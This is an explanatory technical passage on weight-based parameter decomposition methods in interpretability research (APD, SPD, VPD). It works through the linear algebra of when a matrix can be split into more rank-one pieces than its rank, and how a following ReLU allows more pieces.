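# When weight decomposition can split a matrix past its rank, and layers that act as one linear map

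## Weight matrices, rank and parameter decomposition

A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that rewrite each of these matrices as a sum of simpler ones. They try to find a sum in which the network needs only a few of the terms on any single input. Researchers hope that each term, or small group of terms, then corresponds to one thing the network does. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the first method in this line of work in January 2025, and researchers at the company Goodfire have developed it since.

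In small test networks, parameter decomposition methods split the matrix before a nonlinear step into one piece for each thing the network computes, but leave the matrix after that step whole. Whether this is a flaw in the methods or a property of the network depends on some linear algebra and on each matrix's position in the network.

### Matrices and rank

A weight matrix with m rows and n columns takes a vector (a list of numbers) of length n and returns a vector of length m. Each entry of the output is a weighted sum of the input's entries. This map is linear, which means that scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs.

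The simplest nonzero matrices have rank one. A rank-one matrix is the product u vᵀ of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ. It takes the dot product of v with the input (the sum of the products of matching entries), then outputs u multiplied by that number. So v is the direction the matrix reads, u is the direction it writes, and every output is a multiple of u. For example, if v = (1, 3) and u = (2, 1), the matrix u vᵀ has the rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). For the input (1, 1), the dot product is 1 + 3 = 4 and the output is (8, 4). For the input (3, −1), the dot product is 3 − 3 = 0 and the output is (0, 0).

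The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, which is also the fewest rank-one matrices that can sum to it. It can't exceed the number of rows or the number of columns. The 2-by-2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), returns every input unchanged, so its outputs fill the plane and its rank is two. It can be split into a piece that copies the first coordinate and a piece that copies the second, or into the matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, ½) and the matrix with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½). It can also be split into more than two rank-one pieces. For example, three matrices that project onto directions 120 degrees apart, each scaled by two thirds, sum to the identity.

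*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) points out that a weight matrix generally has many decompositions, and that the weights alone do not determine which pieces correspond to mechanisms the network uses. This is the central difficulty, and choosing among the decompositions requires looking at the network's behaviour on data.

### Where the matrices sit in a language model

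Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream at every position in the text. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a direction one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it.

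Some layers are attention layers, which move information between positions. The others are MLP blocks (for "multilayer perceptron"), which work on one position at a time. An MLP block holds two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them:

new stream = x + W_out · σ(W_in · x)

Here x is the stream. The matrix W_in, also called MLP up, maps it to a longer vector with one entry per neuron. The nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron separately. The simplest common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged; the GELU is a smoothed version. Then W_out, also called MLP down, maps the result back to the size of the stream. Without σ, the block would be equivalent to the single matrix W_out W_in.

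For example, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a small four-layer transformer with about 67 million parameters, a stream of 768 numbers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP block. Its W_in has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, and its W_out has 768 rows and 3,072 columns. Neither can have a rank above 768. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score for each of the 50,277 tokens (words and word fragments) in the vocabulary. A token with a higher score is a more likely continuation of the text.

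The output of W_in goes directly through a nonlinearity, neuron by neuron, while the output of W_out is only added to a sum. Later layers take that sum as input and apply their own nonlinearities, but after the last layer only a rescaling step and the unembedding remain. Many of the toy networks that researchers use for testing have a single MLP block followed by a linear readout, so no nonlinearity is applied to the output of W_out.

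### Features and superposition

Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a network represents a property of its input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", as a direction in its activations (the vectors that pass between the matrices). They call such a property a feature. Under this assumption, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value for that input.

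A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that small ReLU networks can represent more features than they have dimensions if the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. They named this superposition. The directions must then overlap, so a readout of one feature picks up some unwanted signal from the others, which is called interference. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the total squared overlap, counting each pair in both orders. For five features in a plane the bound is 7.5, and directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon reach it exactly.

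Interference is tolerable when a nonlinearity can remove it. In the smallest case, Shi and colleagues consider two features, each either 0 or 1, that share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, except when both features are on, because h is then zero and both look absent. If each feature is on 5 percent of the time, independently of the other, this happens on one input in 400, and the ReLU readout accounts for about 95 percent of each feature's variance. The best linear readout accounts for exactly half, however rare the features are.

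Three features in a plane behave similarly if their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is on, with positive value t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. If all three are on with equal values, their vectors sum to zero, so no readout can distinguish this input from one with no features on.

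A matrix that maps five features into a two-dimensional space has rank two, but its natural description has five parts, one for each feature. A decomposition method limited to as many parts as the rank could not find all five.

### What a decomposition has to satisfy

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets out three requirements for splitting a network's weights into pieces. The pieces should sum to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input, and each should be simple, in the sense that it spans few ranks and few layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons, which together form one piece. Setting that piece to zero (ablating it) should not change the output on an input where the fact plays no part.

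These requirements are not sufficient. Braun and colleagues describe a decomposition that meets them but reveals nothing about the original network. It consists of specialist networks, each good at one of the original's tasks but unrelated to how the original works inside, plus a filler piece equal to the original weights minus all the specialists. The pieces sum exactly to the original weights, and one specialist is enough for any input. Braun and colleagues therefore also require that the pieces not needed for an input can be ablated wholly or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. The specialist decomposition fails this test because removing some of the specialists while keeping the filler piece ruins the output. A decomposition that passes the stricter test is called mechanistically faithful, while one whose pieces only sum to the right weights is called parameter-faithful.

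The same test detects pieces that cancel each other. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output by 3, so both count as needed under the stricter rule.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) mention two ways a piece of a weight matrix can be unneeded. The piece may read a direction orthogonal to the current activations, so that the value it reads is zero. Or it may read a nonzero value, but a later ReLU outputs zero anyway, so the piece's effect goes no further. The second way requires a nonlinearity somewhere after the matrix.

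The approach also depends on what Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity, the assumption that if a network has distinct mechanisms, they combine by adding their weights. This held approximately in their toy networks, and they leave whether it holds in larger ones as an empirical question. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Olah and colleagues doubt it.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

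The method behind most of the evidence on undivided matrices is Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, or SPD, from June 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, begin by writing each weight matrix W as a sum of C rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each V_c is a read direction and each U_c is a write direction. The researcher picks C in advance, and C may be larger than the number of rows or columns of W. The directions start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them while the original network stays frozen.

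One term of the training loss is the squared difference between each entry of W and the matching entry of Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ, averaged over all the weights in the network. This term trains the sum to match W, but infinitely many different sums equal W, and this term alone does not distinguish between them.

Causal importance is a number g_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. It sets the smallest fraction of the subcomponent that must remain, so a value of 1 allows no ablation, 0.95 allows a cut of up to 5 percent, and 0 should allow any amount. Measuring these numbers directly would take far too many trials, so SPD trains a very small neural network for each subcomponent to predict them. In the toy experiments, that network's only input is V_cᵀa, the number its subcomponent reads from the activation vector a entering the matrix.

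SPD then tests the predictions with random ablations. For each subcomponent it draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 and computes a mask:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

Each mask m_c is drawn at random between g_c and 1. The method runs the network with the new matrix Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ, and the reconstruction loss measures how far the output moves from the original. A second version of the loss masks one layer at a time, which makes the training signal less noisy. One random draw per training step was enough. Over many steps the draws sample many combinations of masks, so a decomposition that works only when certain low-importance subcomponents are off will keep producing errors.

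Without the last loss term, the method could make every subcomponent fully important on every input, so that all masks equal 1 and the reconstruction is perfect. The last term prevents this by penalising the sum of |g_c|^p over all subcomponents, where p is 1 or 2 in the toy experiments. Its weight is small, between about 0.003 and 0.000005, against 1 for each reconstruction loss. The penalty lowers the importances, and the reconstruction loss raises them again where the output would otherwise suffer. Together they also move the read and write directions towards an arrangement in which more subcomponents are dispensable on more inputs.

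Under these rules, splitting a subcomponent helps only if the network can do without the resulting pieces at different times. If SPD cut a needed subcomponent into two halves, both would still be needed, so both would have an importance near 1 and the penalty would go up. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as the reason that the penalty still produces sparse importances with p above 1.

Some mechanisms need more than one rank, so several subcomponents belong together as one component. These subcomponents can be recognized because they are always needed on the same inputs. Braun and colleagues justify the grouping by description length. Identifying which of C subcomponents is in use takes log₂(C) bits, and specifying how strongly it is used takes another α bits. Two subcomponents that always occur together take 2 log₂(C) + 2α bits to describe separately but only log₂(C) + 2α as one component,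 since a single label covers both. In the SPD experiments, the subcomponents were grouped by eye, because the known structure of the toy networks made the grouping plain.

### Before and after SPD

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the method in the January 2025 paper, splits a network into pieces that are each as large as the whole network. It uses gradients to estimate how much each piece matters on an input, keeps a preset number of the highest-scoring pieces, and trains their sum to reproduce the network's output, with an extra penalty on their rank. Bushnaq and colleagues found that APD uses a lot of memory and is very sensitive to the preset number, and nobody knows the right value in advance for a realistic network.

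Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD's successor, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), in 2026, and it is the version that has been applied to a full, if small, language model. VPD keeps SPD's random masks and adds adversarial ones. Gradient ascent finds these by searching, within the range that the importances permit, for the masks that damage the output most, and training then reduces that damage. VPD also gives each matrix a delta-component, defined as W minus the sum of all its subcomponents, so that together they sum exactly to W. The delta-component always has importance zero, so the network should work with or without it. Training also penalizes subcomponents that are needed very often, to discourage a single rank-one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs.

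A recent method from Cao and colleagues drops VPD's weight-sum and ablation losses, which gave mixed or negative results in their experiments. It ties each piece to a feature in the activations and requires only that the active pieces reproduce the matrix's output. They applied it to single matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B. SPD and VPD require pieces to survive ablation, so a method with looser rules might still split a matrix that they leave undivided.

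The best-known alternative works from activations instead of decomposing the weights. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) describes a transcoder as a wider MLP layer with few active units at a time, trained to imitate a model's own MLP layer. It replaces the original computation, and its parts don't have to add up to the original weights.

That missing rule matters most for a layer that is a linear map. A transcoder with more units can always approximate such a map using narrower units that each handle a smaller set of inputs, which is called feature splitting. Braun and colleagues predicted that parameter decomposition would instead return the whole map as one component, however many components were available.

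SPD's results fit the prediction, but they are still strange. In a toy network that squeezes five features into two dimensions, SPD splits the first matrix, which has rank two, into five pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a 2-by-2 identity matrix directly after it and allowed 20 subcomponents, SPD split the identity matrix into only two. In a larger toy network, where 50 neurons handle 100 input features, SPD splits W_in into 100 pieces but W_out into 50, exactly its rank, and nearly all 50 are used whichever feature is on. The identity matrix handles the same five features as the matrix before it, and W_out handles the same hundred as W_in. SPD had enough subcomponents for one piece per feature in all four matrices, yet it stopped at the rank in two of them.

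## When a purely linear layer can be split past its rank

A matrix's rank is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that can sum to it, but there is no largest number. Any piece u vᵀ is also the sum of two copies of ½ u vᵀ, or of u aᵀ and u (v − a)ᵀ for any vector a, so even a rank-one matrix can be split into a hundred pieces. Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to break a matrix into rank-one pieces, returns only as many pieces as the rank because its read directions must be at right angles to one another. Parameter decomposition doesn't require right angles. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method to an SVD that returns more pieces than the rank and looks for pieces with similar effects further down the network.

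The ablation test limits the number of useful pieces. When no nonlinearity follows a layer, this limit follows from a few lines of linear algebra. The derivations come directly from the definition of ablation, except where they cite a source.

### The orthogonality condition

Suppose the output Wx must stay exactly the same on every input x in the data. If W is a sum of pieces u_c v_cᵀ, then piece c adds u_c (v_c · x) to the output. Removing piece c alone therefore leaves the output unchanged only if its read direction v_c is orthogonal to x. If several pieces have read directions orthogonal to x, ablating them in any combination, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.

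In this exact case, every importance is 0 or 1, because cutting a piece by 5 percent shifts the output by 5 percent of u_c (v_c · x), and any nonzero shift is an error. SPD's importance penalty therefore counts the pieces with nonzero readings. Bushnaq and colleagues note that with no noise or rounding, and no influence from inactive mechanisms, any positive weight on this penalty would make the desired decomposition the best one. In the exact linear case, the best decomposition is the one with the fewest nonzero readings per input.

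The condition for ablating a piece depends only on what the piece reads and which inputs occur, not on the write directions.

### Linearly independent features

Suppose each input is a weighted sum of a few feature directions f₁, …, f_k. If these directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, each feature i has a dual read vector v_i, with v_i · f_i = 1 and v_i · f_j = 0 for every other feature j. Piece i of the split is the matrix (W f_i) v_iᵀ, which maps f_i to W f_i and every other feature direction to zero. If an input contains only features 2 and 7, pieces 2 and 7 produce the whole output and the other pieces output zero.

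The sum of the k pieces agrees with W on every input made of these features. If the features don't span the input space, W may differ from the sum by a remainder, but the remainder acts only on directions that no input uses, so it never affects the output.

This construction does not use the matrix's rank. In the toy network with five features in two dimensions, the first matrix has two rows and five columns, and each feature is one entry of the input vector. The dual read vector of the third feature is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), so its piece is the third column of W with zeros everywhere else. The matrix has rank two but splits into five pieces, one needed for each feature. Braun and colleagues treat these single-column matrices as the network's true mechanisms.

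The five-way split also uses the fewest pieces per input on average. Suppose the columns of W point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with the first along the horizontal axis. Splitting W by rows gives only two pieces. The top row is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), so its piece is needed for all five features. The bottom row is (0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59, −0.95), so its piece is needed for four. Over the five inputs with a single feature, that makes nine uses. The best possible pair of pieces still needs eight, while the five-column split needs only five.

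The features don't have to be at right angles. In the larger toy network, the 100 input features are random unit vectors in a stream of 1,000 dimensions. They overlap slightly but are almost certainly linearly independent, so 100 dual read vectors exist. Each is only about 5 percent longer than its feature. The dual vectors get longer as features get closer together. Two unit vectors at an angle θ have dual vectors of length 1/sin θ, which is 5.8 at ten degrees. The split is still exact, but a long read vector amplifies any noise in the input.

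Independence is also necessary for a clean split. If a piece gives a nonzero output on f_i and zero on every other feature, then f_i cannot be a weighted sum of the others, because the piece is linear and would give zero on that sum. A d-dimensional space contains at most d independent vectors, so the number of features that can each have their own piece is at most the number of columns of W, which is its input dimension.

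### More features than dimensions

Under superposition, k features lie in d dimensions, with k > d. Suppose the features are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. A nonzero read vector can then be orthogonal to at most d − 1 of them, because only the zero vector is orthogonal to d independent directions in d dimensions. Every piece is therefore needed for at least k − d + 1 features.

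Now suppose W is injective, meaning it maps different inputs to different outputs. Its rank is then d, so any decomposition has at least d pieces, and these are used at least d(k − d + 1) times in total over the k single-feature inputs. Choosing any d of the features and taking their dual read vectors reaches this minimum. Each further piece would add at least k − d + 1 uses and save none.

The smallest case is three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with the identity matrix as W. The formula gives 2 × (3 − 2 + 1) = 4 uses. Take f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). The dual read vectors of f₁ and f₂ are v₁ = (1, 0.577) and v₂ = (0, 1.155), and the pieces f₁v₁ᵀ and f₂v₂ᵀ sum to the identity. The features f₁ and f₂ each need only their own piece, but f₃ needs both because it equals −f₁ − f₂. No exact decomposition gets the total down to three uses, which would require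 each feature to need only one piece. With three pieces, each piece would be needed for at least two features, making at least six uses.

The choice of f₁ and f₂ was arbitrary, since any two of the three features would work equally well. If some features are more common than others, the choice that uses the fewest pieces on average makes the rarest feature use both. That preference comes only from the feature frequencies in the data, because nothing in the network singles out one pair.

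A piece can be unneeded for at most d − 1 of the k features, which is a smaller share as k grows. The share is at most one in five for the five features that pass through the 2-by-2 identity in the toy network, and less than 8 percent for 10,000 features in 768 dimensions. A piece is unneeded even less often on inputs with several features at once, since it must give zero on the whole combination. Nearly every piece is then needed on nearly every input, and the matrix acts as a global linear map, which the network uses in the same way on every input.

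General position matters for these counts, but extra pieces are useless even without it. Suppose the read vectors of some decomposition are linearly dependent, so that one of them, say v₁, is a weighted sum Σ a_c v_c of the others. Then

u₁v₁ᵀ = Σ a_c u₁v_cᵀ

and each term on the right can be merged into the piece that already reads v_c, by changing its write vector from u_c to u_c + a_c u₁. This removes one piece. The remaining read vectors are the same as before, so on every input the remaining pieces are needed exactly when they were needed before. Repeating the step leaves a decomposition with linearly independent read vectors, and there can't be more of those than W has columns. For an injective matrix, the number of columns equals the rank, so splitting it past its rank never pays, whatever the features are and however they combine.

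An injective map can still split into separate parts. For example, take the 4-by-4 identity with six features, three in the plane of the first two coordinates and three in the plane of the last two. Each plane can have two pieces that are zero on the other plane, so the six single-feature inputs use pieces 4 + 4 = 8 times in total. With six features in general position in four dimensions, the minimum would be 4 × 3 = 12. Both cases have four pieces, so the split doesn't go past the rank, but in the first case the matrix consists of two components used by different inputs. The planes don't have to be at right angles, as long as they meet only at zero.

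### Three features and the matrix 5I

It may still seem natural to give each feature a piece that reads along the feature's own direction. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the January 2025 paper on APD, has an example that shows what goes wrong. The matrix is 5I, which has the rows (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the features are the same three unit vectors 120 degrees apart. It should multiply each feature by five, so the obvious pieces are 5f₁f₁ᵀ, 5f₂f₂ᵀ and 5f₃f₃ᵀ. Written out by rows, they are:

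- (5, 0) and (0, 0)
- (1.25, −2.165) and (−2.165, 3.75)
- (1.25, 2.165) and (2.165, 3.75)

These sum to 7.5I, which is half as large again as the original matrix.

The excess comes from interference. When the first feature is on with value 1, its own piece outputs 5f₁, which is already correct. The other two pieces each read −½, so they output −2.5f₂ and −2.5f₃. These add up to another 2.5f₁ because f₂ + f₃ = −f₁.

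Scaling all three pieces by two thirds, as in the earlier three-way split of the identity, makes the sum exactly 5I. But the first feature's own piece then supplies only 3.33f₁ of the 5f₁, and the remaining third comes from the interference of the other two. Ablating the other two would cut the output by a third, and the mask can't make up the shortfall because it can't scale a piece up. All three pieces are therefore needed for each of the three features, which makes nine uses, compared with four for the best pair.

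Braun and colleagues give the usual explanation, arguing that adding components to a linear map can't lower the loss because the components would no longer sum to the original weights. That is true of the full-strength pieces, but the rescaled pieces do sum to the original weights and are ruled out by the ablation test instead.

A third option is to keep the full-strength pieces and add a filler of −2.5I, which makes the sum correct. The active feature's piece would then be enough by itself, as with the specialist networks in the earlier example. But the filler and the other two pieces cancel only when all three are present. If the first feature is on and a random mask keeps the filler but removes pieces 2 and 3, the output is 2.5f₁. If the mask keeps piece 2 but removes piece 3 and the filler, the output is (6.25, −2.17), which is about a third too long and 19 degrees off. Bushnaq and colleagues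 describe this failure for any two-dimensional mechanism that a method tries to split into many specialised pieces. Random or adversarial masks turn on many pieces that should be unnecessary, which makes the output too large and points it in the wrong direction.

A transcoder can handle this example because it adds a nonlinearity. Its ReLU removes the false readings along these three directions, so three units that write 5f₁, 5f₂ and 5f₃ give exactly the right output whenever the input is a single feature. No matrix can apply such a threshold. Heimersheim accepts the conclusion that 5I should count as a single component.

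### The trace argument

The factor of one and a half in the example comes from a general rule about tight frames, which are sets of vectors whose outer products f fᵀ sum to a multiple of the identity. The three vectors 120 degrees apart are a standard example, which *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (2011) calls the Mercedes-Benz frame. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) states that when N unit vectors in d dimensions form a tight frame, the multiple is N/d. Three vectors in a plane give 3/2, so five times the sum of their outer products is 7.5I. The five vectors of the pentagon give 5/2.

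Tight frames are exactly the arrangements with the least interference. The 2018 paper cites a theorem that the sum of squared dot products over all ordered pairs of N unit vectors, including each vector paired with itself, is at least N²/d, with equality only for tight frames. Removing the self-pairs gives the lower bound on interference from Shi and colleagues. So even a network that minimizes interference between its features still has full-strength pieces that overshoot by the same factor in every direction.

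The reason is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace of u vᵀ is the dot product u · v, and the trace of a sum is the sum of the traces. *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices* (2017) uses this to show that if the outer products of n vectors of squared length c in d dimensions sum to aI, then da = nc. In the example, the three pieces are outer products of vectors with squared length 5, and 2 × 7.5 = 3 × 5.

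The same argument works for any read directions, even if the features don't form a tight frame. Let W be the d-by-d identity, and suppose each of n pieces reproduces its own feature on its own, so that u_i (v_i · f_i) = f_i. Then the write vector u_i is f_i divided by v_i · f_i, so each piece has trace u_i · v_i = 1, whatever v_i is. The traces of the n pieces add up to n and the identity has trace d, so the pieces can sum to the identity only if n = d.

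Any other injective matrix W has a left inverse L, so LW = I. Multiplying each piece of a decomposition of W on the left by L gives a decomposition of the identity. A piece that gave the right output for its feature now returns the feature itself, so the count is again d.

High-dimensional spaces don't avoid this problem, even though thousands of directions can be almost orthogonal there and each piece would pick up very little from any one other feature. If each piece writes along its own feature and supplies a share s_i of what that feature needs, taking the trace shows that the shares sum to d, so the average share is d/n. With 7,680 features in 768 dimensions, each feature's own piece supplies a tenth of its output on average. The other nine tenths come from interference, made up of thousands of small contributions, so a method that ablated them all would lose most of the output.

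*A Short Course on Frame Theory* gives a recipe that turns any set of vectors spanning the space into a tight frame whose outer products sum to exactly the identity. It also gives a theorem that if all the vectors in such a frame have length one, they must form an orthonormal basis, so there are only d of them and they are at right angles. In interpretability, *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) computes the sum of outer products, called the frame operator, from weight matrices to describe how each feature's length is distributed over the operator's eigenvectors.

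### The shape of the matrix

The trace argument applies only when W is injective. A wide matrix, with more columns than rows, always maps some different inputs to the same output, so no matrix L can undo it. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the 2-by-5 matrix, whose five features are independent in the input space and overlap only after W maps them into the plane. The identity matrix that follows receives these features already overlapping.

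So in the exact linear case, the limit is the number of independent input directions, which is at most the number of columns. This gives the following counts for the toy networks.

| Matrix | Rows × columns | Features | Highest possible rank | Limit on useful pieces | Pieces SPD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix, small toy network | 2 × 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Inserted identity | 2 × 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
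| W_in, larger toy network | 50 × 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| W_out, larger toy network | 1,000 × 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The limit matches SPD's result in all four cases, although the calculation ignores the ReLU. The match for W_in is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD only 100 subcomponents there, so it could not have found more. Still, the matrices' shapes alone are enough to explain the counts, so the counts can't show that W_in split because a nonlinearity follows it, or that W_out stayed whole because none does.

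In the toy network, the stream is 20 times as wide as the MLP layer, so W_in is wide and W_out is tall. Language models have the opposite shapes. In the 67-million-parameter transformer, the MLP layer is four times as wide as the stream. Without a nonlinearity, the limit for its W_in, which has 768 columns, is 768 pieces, the same as its highest possible rank. The limit for its W_out, which has 3,072 columns, is 3,072 pieces, four times its highest possible rank.

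Whether splitting W_out into more than 768 pieces would help depends on the features its neurons carry. If there are at most 3,072 features and their directions are linearly independent, each can have its own piece. With more features in general position, the advantage soon disappears. For k features, one piece per input dimension requires a total of 3,072(k − 3,071) uses over the single-feature inputs, while the best arrangement with 768 pieces requires 768(k − 767). The two totals are equal at 3,839 features, and beyond that the 768-piece set requires fewer uses.

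Activations that come out of a ReLU are unlikely to be in general position, however, because many of their entries are exactly zero. W_out can therefore be split into its 3,072 columns, one for each neuron. When a neuron outputs zero, its column can be dropped without changing the layer's output. If fewer than a quarter of the neurons are on for an average input, this split uses fewer pieces on average than one with 768 pieces that are always in use. It may not explain much, though. Braun and colleagues call a neuron-by-neuron description of a network perfectly accurate but needlessly long, with parts that each mix several unrelated roles. The split is also no longer exact for GELU neurons like those in the transformer, which usually output a small number instead of zero.

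So if a method finds more than 768 useful pieces in this W_in, the cause must be either the nonlinearity after it or some tolerance for error. In W_out, the shape of the matrix alone could explain the same count.

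## How a following nonlinearity allows more pieces

In the linear case, a piece is unneeded only if it adds exactly zero to the output Wx, because that output has to stay the same. If a ReLU follows the matrix, only ReLU(Wx + b) has to stay the same, where b holds each neuron's bias. A piece can therefore be unneeded even if it changes a neuron's input, as long as the neuron is off with or without the piece.

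Suppose the needed pieces are all present at full strength. An ablation raises the input of an off neuron the most when it removes every unneeded piece that lowers the input and keeps every one that raises it. If the input is still zero or less, no combination of ablations can turn the neuron on. A neuron that is on passes any change in its input through to its output, so the unneeded pieces must still add exactly zero to its input. If every neuron were on for every input, the ReLU would have no effect and the linear limits would apply again.

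### Five features in a plane

Take five features in two dimensions, with unit vectors f₁ to f₅ that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Let W be the 5-by-2 matrix whose rows are these vectors, so that each neuron takes the dot product of the input with one of them, and give every neuron a bias of −0.31. If only the first feature is on, with value 1, the neurons respond as follows.

| Neuron | Input from W | After adding the bias | Output of the ReLU |
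|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.309 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.809 | −1.119 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | −1.119 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | −0.001 | 0 |

Let each piece be one row of W, with zeros in the other rows. The five pieces sum to W exactly because each writes to its own neuron, whereas the full-strength pieces of 5I overshoot. On the first feature, a mask between 0 and 1 keeps piece 2's reading between 0 and 0.309, too small to overcome the bias, and piece 3's between −0.809 and 0, so both neurons stay off. The same holds for pieces 4 and 5, so all four can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination without changing the output. Piece 1 has to stay, because halving it would lower the output from 0.69 to 0.19.

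By symmetry, each piece is needed for exactly one feature, so this rank-two matrix splits into five pieces with five uses in total. No decomposition can have fewer uses, because every feature turns on a neuron that the biases alone would leave off.

Without the ReLU, no decomposition does better than two pieces. The output then includes the readings of 0.309 and −0.809, so a decomposition has to reproduce them. Since W is injective and has two columns, the earlier formula gives a minimum of 2 × (5 − 2 + 1) = 8 uses for any number of pieces, and two pieces achieve it. The five rows would need 25 uses, because no two corners of the pentagon are at right angles and so every row has a nonzero reading on every feature.

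The threshold works only if few features are on. If features 1 and 3 are both on, their vectors add up to 0.618f₂. Neuron 2 then fires at 0.308, while neurons 1 and 3 receive only 0.191 each and stay off. The decomposition marks piece 2 as needed, although feature 2 is absent. This is correct because the network responds to this input as it would to a weak feature 2, and a decomposition should describe what the network computes, including its mistakes.

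### Passing the larger dimension

The pentagon gives five pieces for five neurons, so the count exceeds the matrix's rank but only equals its larger dimension. A LessWrong commenter on the SPD paper suggested that this limit is general, and that SPD could not split an n-by-m matrix into more than max(n, m) subcomponents if all of them are active on a decent fraction of inputs. If so, SPD could not explain an MLP that computes on 500 concepts with a 100-dimensional stream and 200 neurons. The commenter was unsure of the limit and later added that it might apply only where no nonlinearity follows the matrix.

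An SPD author replied that the method can split a matrix into more than max(n, m) subcomponents, but acknowledged that no toy model in the paper shows this directly. The author saw no reason why the method shouldn't be able to, and had decomposed a weight matrix in a tiny language model into far more alive subcomponents than max(n, m). The author called that result very preliminary and advised against relying on it much.

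The author is right in principle, and a small exact example shows it. Take six input dimensions, made up of three planes at right angles to one another, and put a pentagon of five unit features in each plane. Number ten neurons from 1 to 10 around a ring, give each a bias of −0.31, and connect each feature to two of them:

- The first pentagon's features use the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10.
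- The second pentagon's features use the pairs 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9 and 10–1.
- The third pentagon's features use the opposite pairs 1–6, 2–7, 3–8, 4–9 and 5–10.

Each feature has a rank-one piece that reads the feature's direction and writes equally to its two neurons, and W is the sum of the 15 pieces. If one feature is on with value 1, its two neurons each receive 1. The other pieces connected to these neurons read from planes at right angles to the feature, so they add nothing. Every other neuron receives 0.309 or −0.809 and stays off, no matter which unneeded pieces an ablation removes.

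So this 10-by-6 matrix has 15 pieces, each needed for one feature. No two of them sum to a rank-one matrix, because no two share a read or write direction. Ten neurons form 45 pairs, enough for nine pentagons in 18 dimensions, so a 10-by-18 matrix can hold 45 such pieces. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons.

Another participant in the discussion raised a more realistic case. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, recognises many bigrams, which are pairs of consecutive tokens. Suppose the stream holds the sum of one vector for the first token and one for the second, and an MLP layer writes a particular output for each known bigram. There could be far more known bigrams than stream dimensions or neurons. The participant asked whether SPD should find a piece of W_in for each bigram. The SPD author wanted to check the setup for complications, but thought SPD should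 find one component per bigram, active only for that bigram.

A linear layer could not be split this way. The vectors for "red wine" and "white meat" have the same sum as those for "red meat" and "white wine", so a linear piece that reads zero on three of these bigrams also reads zero on the fourth. A threshold after the layer makes the split possible. Suppose the token vectors are perpendicular and have length one, and a piece takes the dot product of its input with half the sum of the "red" and "wine" vectors. The result is 1 on "red wine", ½ on "red meat" and "white wine", and 0 on "white meat". With a bias of −½, a neuron that receives only this piece fires for "red wine" alone.

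The SPD author gave a much higher ceiling, which is that a matrix can't have more circuits than weights. A circuit here is the set of weights that carries out one computation. For the W_in of the 67-million-parameter transformer, the ceiling would be about 2.4 million circuits, compared with 3,072 under the commenter's rule. The author expected W_out to behave differently, because writing each circuit's result back to the stream separately is noisy.

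### Circuits spread over shared neurons

The ten-neuron example works only when one feature is on at a time. If two features from different pentagons are on, a neuron that belongs to neither can receive 0.309 from each, and the total of 0.618 turns it on. More general constructions reduce these errors by spreading each circuit over more neurons.

*Circuits in Superposition*, a post from Apollo Research, describes how to pack many small neural networks into a large one, provided that any input uses only a few of them. Each small network t is a circuit with its own input matrix w_t, and the large network's input matrix has one term for each circuit:

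W_in = Σ_t V_t w_t E_tᵀ

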